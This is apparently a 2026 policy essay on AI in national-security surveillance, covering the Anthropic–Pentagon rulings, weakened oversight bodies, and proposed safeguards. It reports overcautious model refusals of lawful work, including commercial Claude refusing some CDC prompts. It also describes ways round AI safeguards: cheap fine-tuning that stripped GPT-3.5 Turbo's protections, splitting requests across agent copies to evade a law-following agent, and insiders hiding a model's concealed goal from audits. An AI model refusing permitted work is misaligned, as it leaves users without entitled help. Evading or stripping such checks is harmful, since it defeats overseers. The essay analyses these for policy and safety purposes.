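The D.C. Circuit majority instead started from the fact that Anthropic can't control an installed model but can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, which the company acknowledged doing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority held that risk under the newer law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

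Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, but the summary apparently omits a "not".

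Both rulings can stand because the definitions differ. A company can "manipulate" its product openly and for good reasons without being an "adversary". The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings also cover different measures. Lin struck down the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit upheld only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. So a defence contractor can't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon but can use it in work for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

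The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the same complaint about a decision Hegseth made on the same day, after the same dispute. Perhaps a military reason could justify the narrower exclusion on its own, but not a ban that extended to agencies with no security role.

Neither result is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. The government had earlier appealed against Lin's temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

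### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's strongest argument, which Aschenbrenner also makes, is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, not a chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose the targets, and a commander who used several AI models would find it hard to follow different moral rules for each supplier. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, this would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack.

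A model that may refuse is also a practical danger. Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of operations failing because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If an analyst asked a model to trace a foreign terrorist's contacts and several turned out to be Americans, a model trained to avoid domestic surveillance might stop there, even though the search was lawful and urgent. In a milder case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice, but soldiers might not have time to wait for a fix.

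The Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If it really had no interest in those uses, it would have given up little by agreeing to rule them out, though it could reasonably object to a supplier demanding a contractual promise to obey limits it already accepts.

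These arguments justify the Pentagon buying from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. They may also justify keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work for the Pentagon, where ending a contract with Anthropic might not be enough. They don't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in its work for civilian customers.

Anthropic had a good engineering argument on autonomous weapons. It knew from its own tests how Claude failed, and thought the model too unreliable to decide whom to kill. Its argument on surveillance was more political. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended. The first point is right, given how easily a model can read a population's messages. But it is an argument for a new law, and it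 is fair to ask why one company should fill the gap until Congress acts.

People who care about privacy also have reasons not to rely on Anthropic. Someone whose messages the Pentagon reads is not a party to its contract with an AI company, and normally couldn't enforce it. The company could trade away its limit on surveillance in the next negotiation, or a new owner could drop it. Anthropic's limit also didn't protect foreigners abroad, and it covered only "mass" surveillance, which probably wouldn't include an analyst using Claude to look for one student who wanted help with a protest leaflet.

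The ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed Anthropic in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. That is consistent with wanting Congress to set the limits, because someone can think contracts are a poor way to protect privacy and still object when the government punishes a company for trying to use them that way.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI promised was "safety theater", though he was describing a rival on a very bad day for his own company.

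After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it was adding a clause under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from brokers. This improves on a promise only to follow the law, since the government doesn't count buying data as surveillance.

Two parts of OpenAI's wording are ambiguous. The word "intentionally" might exclude Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching foreigners, as under Section 702. The clause also begins by tying its promise to "applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what was already illegal. If the dispute reached a court, the court might reject that reading because it would make the clause pointless.

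Much less is public about the Pentagon's contracts with other AI companies. Some of these companies may have negotiated exceptions or technical safeguards despite Hegseth's January order. Their terms are hard to compare with Anthropic's without the full texts.

The word "lawful" is a problem because the agency's own lawyers usually decide first what it means. They did so with Stellar Wind, and agencies kept making unlogged searches with filters until the surveillance court reportedly ruled against them. A developer whose model had helped with those searches under an "any lawful use" clause might have had no breach to complain about before the ruling. Afterwards, it would have struggled to tell whether there had been one, because the ruling is still secret. The clause's effect also changes whenever a president rewrites an executive order on intelligence, even if nobody renegotiates the contract.

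A ban on a named activity is better because it doesn't change with the law. If a contract barred an agency from using a model to profile Americans from bulk data, a new legal opinion wouldn't lift the ban, though someone would still have to notice any breach.

### How much a refusal can prevent

Anthropic couldn't have noticed a violation of its limits on Claude's use, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. The company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude and couldn't read its prompts. A monitor in the government version scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance in 2025, the company would probably have found out from a leak.

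Training the model to refuse would work better, because it would still refuse wherever it was deployed. But the D.C. Circuit treated the ability to do this as grounds for exclusion. If its ruling survives, a developer that builds an effective refusal into a model will give the Pentagon a stronger legal reason to stop buying from it than a developer that relies on an unenforceable contract clause would.

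A refusal can still make a government demand public. Because Anthropic refused, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted AI without company restrictions on surveillance, and members of Congress who want to legislate now have a specific dispute to work from. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK, by contrast, gave the government what it asked for and kept quiet for 30 years.

Companies also have some bargaining power when their models are better than anyone else's. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. In April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though Pentagon officials had called the company a security threat and its exclusion was still in force.

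But not every developer could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had other customers, money for two lawsuits and a product the government wanted. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A small company that got most of its income from defence work might accept any terms the Pentagon offered. Lin's ruling would help such a company only if it could stay in business until it won its own case.

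If one company refuses, an agency can still use a competitor's model. For surveillance, that model may not need to be very good, since sorting messages and matching records take much less skill than finding new software flaws. Anthropic's refusal might delay a programme that depended on Claude by a few months while the agency switched suppliers. Refusal would prevent the programme only if every capable developer refused and the government couldn't build or download a substitute.

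## Would the proposed safeguards hold?

Anthropic's limits on Claude depended on one company's contract. Researchers and campaigners have proposed stronger safeguards, some legal and some built into the AI systems. Four questions help to judge each one: who can dismiss the checker, what the checker can see, whether it can stop an action, and whether it understands the system. The first has become the most pressing because President Trump has dismissed many of the officials who check the executive branch since January 2025, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to protect them from dismissal.

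### A watchdog without a quorum

During the Biden administration, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU proposed in an article that an independent authority review all AI in national security systems. They modeled it on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can read classified documents and question agency staff. The new authority could also examine a model's training data and tests, and each agency would have to tell it about new AI systems. If a system's risks to liberty outweighed the need for it, the authority could recommend, but not order, that the agency stop using it.

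Patel and Toomey wanted the authority to have far more resources than the PCLOB, which had 25 staff in 2023, only one listed as a technologist. The PCLOB's budget was $12.3 million, or about $7 for every $100,000 the country had spent on counterterrorism in 2018. Even Bogen, who supported giving the PCLOB a role in AI, conceded that it might not be able to "look under the hood" of a model itself and would then have to check that the agencies had done so.

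The board's more serious weakness was that a president could remove its members. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the board couldn't open or close projects without a quorum, although staff could continue work that members had already approved.

In April 2026, as Congress prepared to vote on Section 702, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the programme. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the report expressed concern that the FBI might now be searching the programme's data for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". The board replied that it was following rules its full membership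 had adopted in October 2024.

The report still had some value. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed it and points out that it explained one of the FBI's filter tools and disclosed that the bureau now records each use of the tool as a search. But in 2023 the full board had split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans, with Williams in the minority. After the removals, only the minority's view was represented on the board.

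Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A trial judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but a D.C. Circuit panel suspended the ruling in July. In its order, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the panel said that Congress must use clear language to restrict a president's power to remove officials, and that the law creating the board contains none. Courts have sometimes inferred protection from removal for officials who decide cases, but the PCLOB only analyses and advises.

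Lawyers for the two men reply, reasonably, that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a clause in its founding law that said members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The appeals court heard this argument in November 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if the two members win, they will have missed nearly two years of the board's work, including the votes on Section 702.

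### Powerful or independent?

Congress could write a clear protection against dismissal into the law, but the Supreme Court might now strike it down. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices ruled 6–3 that a president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that an agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power, and that officers who exercise that power must answer to the president.

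This makes it hard to give a civilian AI regulator both power and independence. If it could license or stop models, a president could probably dismiss its leaders at will, because it would be enforcing the law against companies. An advisory board has a better claim to protection because it gives no orders to companies. Even that claim is uncertain, since the Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors, but it cited the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

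Congress could still require Senate confirmation, set procedures that an agency must follow before acting, or require a supermajority of members for important decisions. Under a supermajority rule, a licensing body with members from both parties might need at least one vote from the president's opponents. Congress could also set a quorum. That makes sense for a regulator that shouldn't act without enough members, but it is dangerous for a watchdog because a president could stop new inquiries by dismissing members. The law could instead let a watchdog's staff open inquiries and report to Congress whenever too many seats are empty.

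The watchdog could also sit in the legislative branch, within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The president can't dismiss the office's head, who serves a 15-year term. But its auditors couldn't license or stop a model, because officials under Congress's control can't enforce laws. Intelligence agencies have also resisted the office's requests for access, so Congress would have to give it a clear right to their AI records.

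The president could therefore probably dismiss the head of a civilian testing agency. Separating the agency from intelligence work could still help, as separating nuclear safety from nuclear promotion did. The law could bar the agency from collecting intelligence or borrowing staff from the NSA, and require it to report software flaws to the companies that can fix them.

The tester's career staff would also have more protection than intelligence officers do. In October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers override the civil service laws (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Chuzi argues that this and a similar ruling matter to other career workers who received the same kind of dismissal letter (2026, *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*). Chuzi represents fired employees, and higher courts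 may disagree with Furman.

Most of those laws don't cover the CIA or the NSA. In July 2026 an appeals court stopped the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office from firing officers who had worked on diversity programmes unless the officers could seek reassignment or appeal. But the judges said it was undisputed that the officers had no right to keep their jobs, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. An engineer who refused to alter a test result would be somewhat safer at the Commerce Department than at the NSA.

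### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general have been among the most effective checks on the agencies. Their investigators found the errors in the applications to surveil Carter Page and reviewed the FBI's searches for information about Americans. They can examine classified files, though the Defense Secretary and intelligence chiefs can block an inquiry on national security grounds if they tell Congress. Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't order an agency to stop what it is doing.

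Trump fired 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). The reason given, in a two-sentence email, was "changing priorities". By law a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason for each dismissal, and Trump had given neither. Eight of those fired sued, including the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch.

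Judge Ana Reyes wrote in September 2025 that it was "obvious" President Trump had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without the required notice. She still refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. She also put off deciding on other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The notice rule did almost nothing to restrain Trump when he ignored it, though it can embarrass a president who follows it.

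Most of the posts then stayed vacant for more than eight months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research institute. The center also describes reports that the acting inspector general at the Federal Housing Finance Agency lost the job for trying to give information to Congress and prosecutors. Bill Pulte, who later became acting intelligence chief, ran that agency. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined, and it doubts that most replacements are independent.

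The offices kept working because career staff run most inquiries. The Justice Department's office published its review of FBI searches in October 2025, well after the firings, and included criticisms of the bureau. But a routine review ordered by Congress is easier to finish than an investigation of something the president personally wants.

Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that official overseers miss, and they often understand the systems better than the overseers do. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Later rules forbid retaliation, but the executive branch mostly enforces them itself, and the employee generally can't sue.

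The best-known test of the intelligence whistleblower law came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence missed the seven-day deadline for sending it to the congressional intelligence committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that the law didn't require him to forward it. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they had it within weeks. Trump fired him the following April. The law worked in the end, but mainly because Atkinson was willing to risk his job, and his firing may discourage future inspectors general from doing the same.

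Staff at AI companies have less complete protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It probably wouldn't cover an engineer who learned that an agency was using her company's model to compile files on protesters. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more kinds of reports. Neither measure would help much if AI reduced the number of people who knew about an abuse.

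### Limits on data and time

Some safeguards don't depend on a watchdog's orders. For example, a statute could bar agencies from reusing data they obtained through AI oversight, so that a report about a break-in couldn't become a lead for an intelligence analyst or evidence against a bystander.

A civilian body could handle AI incident reports much as NASA handles pilots' reports of near-misses. NASA has no power to punish pilots. It removes names before anyone else studies the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to penalise the pilot. Accidents and crimes are exceptions. The civilian body could similarly delete bystanders' conversations before passing technical details to the NSA. The exception for crimes would need narrow wording, because many AI incidents involve hacking and could fall under it.

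The census shows how such a ban can fail. Federal law required the Census Bureau to keep Americans' answers confidential, but in 1942 Congress lifted the protection for the war. The following year the Bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A statute is much harder to change than an executive order, but Congress can still suspend it in the kind of emergency that makes abuse likely. Deleting unnecessary data is safer, since a later Congress can't authorise the use of records that no longer exist.

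A ban would also need a way for people to learn about violations and go to court over them. Congress could require agencies to notify people after a fixed delay, and could let them sue for a set amount of damages without proving financial loss.

The president can dismiss any of the officials above, but can't cancel an expiry date written into law. Congress normally needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to take a power away, but once a power expires, the president needs Congress to restore it. An expiry date for AI powers would need a shorter transition period than Section 702's, which let collection continue after the law lapsed.

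### The list that lasted 19 months

Executive rules are the easiest safeguards to adopt or revoke. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and his administration published an accompanying framework that prohibited certain uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their rights to free speech or assembly, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. The word "solely" left room for an official to find a second reason, but the list was specific enough for staff to know what to refuse.

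Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded and replaced NSM-25, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* explains. The list depended on NSM-25 for its authority, so it almost certainly lost its force at the same time. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend too much on single suppliers.

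The Constitution and privacy statutes still apply. Trump's memorandum also forbids using AI to "censor free speech" or conduct unlawful surveillance, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026). But a ban on *unlawful* surveillance adds little to existing law. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the administration's two June directives as a more "custodial" approach to AI. The administration may be more careful about foreign theft and faulty models without being more careful about civil liberties.

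### Logs, keys and audits

Technical safeguards could make some abuses harder to hide or carry out, whoever is president. The simplest is a tamper-evident log. A computer records each search and calculates a short code, called a hash, from that record and the previous hash. If someone later deletes a record, the hashes after it no longer match. The agency could hide the deletion by recalculating those hashes, so a court or another outside body would have to receive the latest hash every hour. That body could then prove, without seeing any secret searches, that someone had changed the log.

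Such a log might have revealed the destruction of the NSA's watch-list records from the 1960s. Catching searches like those made with the unlogged filters would require the database itself to reject any request it couldn't record. Someone would still have to read the log and understand what the requests meant.

Requiring several people to approve an action can stop it before it happens. An agency could encrypt the personal data in incident reports and divide the key among several holders. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key. More complicated curves can require three or more holders.

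The protection depends mainly on who holds the shares of the key. If three of the five holders work for the president and any three can unlock the data, the two outsiders can't stop them. Requiring four would mean that at least one outsider, perhaps a judge, had to agree. The Clipper chip had no such check, because the executive branch held both halves of its key. Even a good arrangement depends on the holders questioning requests, and once they unlock the data, someone can copy it.

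Hidden loyalties in a model need a different kind of check. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

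That is encouraging, but the concealed goal was artificial, and the teams knew they were looking for something. A government insider who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model could also try to evade the known tests. The experiment does suggest that outside auditors need deep access, which a security agency would be reluctant to give. They would also need a hash of the exact model they tested, so the agency couldn't install a different one afterwards.

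### Law-following AI

The most ambitious proposal would build the check into the AI system. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their users only within the law. They call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen". Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would start by having agents follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and they want legislation to impose legal duties directly on the agents.

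Suppose an official asks such an agent to open a file on everyone who attended a march. The agent would work out what the task involved and look up the relevant law, including the Privacy Act's restrictions on recording how people use their First Amendment rights. If the task was clearly illegal, it would refuse and give its reasons. If it was unclear whether the task was legal, the agent could ask for more facts or refer the question to a lawyer before acting.

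Someone has to decide which interpretation of the law the agent follows, and the agencies' history shows why that choice matters. The CIA's mail opening would have been an easy case, but Stellar Wind would have been harder. An agent that deferred to the Justice Department's secret opinions would have helped with the surveillance. One that relied on its own reading of FISA would probably have refused, but then an AI company would have overruled the president's lawyers, through the way it trained the agent, weeks after the September 11 attacks.

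Courts are best placed to settle such disputes. An agent could follow court rulings over the opinions of government lawyers. If no court had ruled, it could pause until a judge with a security clearance decided. It would need access to secret rulings, including the March 2026 one on filters. Waiting for a judge would be slow, so Congress would have to allow emergency exceptions and require a judge to review them soon afterwards.

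Law-following AI would be more useful against flagrant crimes than where the law is weak, because even a perfectly law-abiding agent could help with surveillance that the law permits. From 2006 it could have helped collect phone records in bulk, because the surveillance court had approved the collection. It could also help analyse location data that an agency bought from a broker, which the government considers legal.

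Officials could also trick an agent by splitting up a task. An official might ask for a summary of a march, then for the names of people who spoke, and then for their addresses. Each request could have an innocent purpose. An agent that remembered all three might recognise the pattern, but a dishonest official could give each request to a separate copy of the agent.

The most serious objection is that the operator can retrain the agent. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may resist such cheap methods better, but an intelligence agency could spend millions of dollars on retraining.

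How far the objection applies depends on who controls the weights. An agency would need the developer's help to retrain a model unless it held the weights or downloaded a model that anyone can use. Congress could require agencies to run AI only on computers that reject any model an outside auditor hasn't approved, and make it a crime to bypass that check. Retraining would then take several people and leave evidence. Those people would know they were removing a model's refusal to break the law, and would struggle to give an innocent reason for it.

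For now, federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. An agent that refuses only illegal acts is compatible in principle with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", but the Pentagon would surely want its own lawyers to decide what was lawful. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer is unlikely to risk selling a model that might refuse something those lawyers had approved, unless Congress requires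 law-following AI from every supplier.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Who can remove or disable it | What it can see | Can it stop an act? | Does it understand the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian tester | The president can probably dismiss its head | Models that developers share | Only if Congress gives it that power | Yes, with enough money and expert staff |
| Ban on reusing data | Congress | Nothing without logs or notice to the people affected | Through the courts, usually afterwards | Judges would need expert help |
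| PCLOB-style board | The president, under the current court order | Classified documents and agency staff | No, it recommends | Poorly at the PCLOB's past staffing |
| Inspectors general | The president | Their own department's files, unless its head blocks the inquiry | No | Varies by office |
| Whistleblowers | Their employer | Whatever their work shows them | Sometimes, by refusing or alerting others | Often very well |
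| Expiry dates | Congress | Nothing | Yes, but only when the power ends | No |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whoever controls the software | Recorded actions | No | No |
| Approval by several people | Whoever chooses the key holders | What the applicant tells them | Yes, beforehand | Depends on the holders |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Whoever controls access to the model | Weights and training data, if allowed | Only if the agency needs a pass to use the model | Partly; the methods are new |
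| Law-following AI | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | Each request, but perhaps not its purpose | Yes, by refusing | It can misjudge the facts or the law |

Using several safeguards helps only if they don't all depend on the same person. If three checks each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a thousand. If one president could disable all three, the chance might be close to 10%. In January 2025, Trump crippled two apparently separate checks, the inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, within days of each other. One person would find it harder to disable a combination of a log whose hashes go to a court, a key share held by a judge and a power that expires.

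### What Congress has considered

By early December, Congress had enacted none of the main surveillance limits proposed in 2026. The House bill on Section 702 got furthest, but it stalled after passing one chamber. The Government Surveillance Reform Act was still waiting for a vote in October. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies introduced their bill on licence plate readers that month.

These bills mostly limit which data an agency can collect, buy or search. That would help against AI surveillance, because a model can't analyse records the agency doesn't have. But the bills would do less about data that agencies already hold.

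Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The new Democratic majorities will still face the president's veto. In his opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch expected a president to veto any bill that reduced his power over the agencies. Supporters of new safeguards could attach them to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.
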